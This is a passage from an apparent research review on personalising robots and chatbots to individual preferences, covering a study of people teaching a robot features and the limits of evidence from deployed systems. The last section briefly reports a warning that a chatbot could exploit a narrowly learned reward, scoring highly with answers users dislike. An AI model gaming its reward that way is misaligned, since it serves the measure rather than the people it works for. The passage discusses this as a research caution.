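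Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach the robot two features by answering 100 questions for each. People rated the learned features as closer to their preferences than the unadjusted ones. The ratings rose with the number of questions but levelled off after about 50. The study shows that people can teach these features, but it doesn't show that they would be happier with the robot, because they judged only displays of what it had learned and never saw it carry out a task.

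The answers also suggest how much a prior from other people could help. For distance from a person, six participants had roughly the same preference, and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a preference and five differed. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that common preferences could provide a starting point, but a robot would have to adjust them for almost half the people. The method itself needs no earlier users or training tasks, so it is an alternative to a learned prior.

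### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these five studies reports results from a deployed system. Cai and colleagues predicted recorded choices and did not train a chatbot to pursue the personal rewards. They warn that a reward learned from a few narrow choices may be especially easy to exploit, so a chatbot could earn a high reward with answers that the user doesn't like. Their method also assumes that preferences stay the same, and Singh and colleagues did not follow their participants over time. To test whether personalisation remains useful, people would need to use such a system for weeks or months and correct it when their preferences change.
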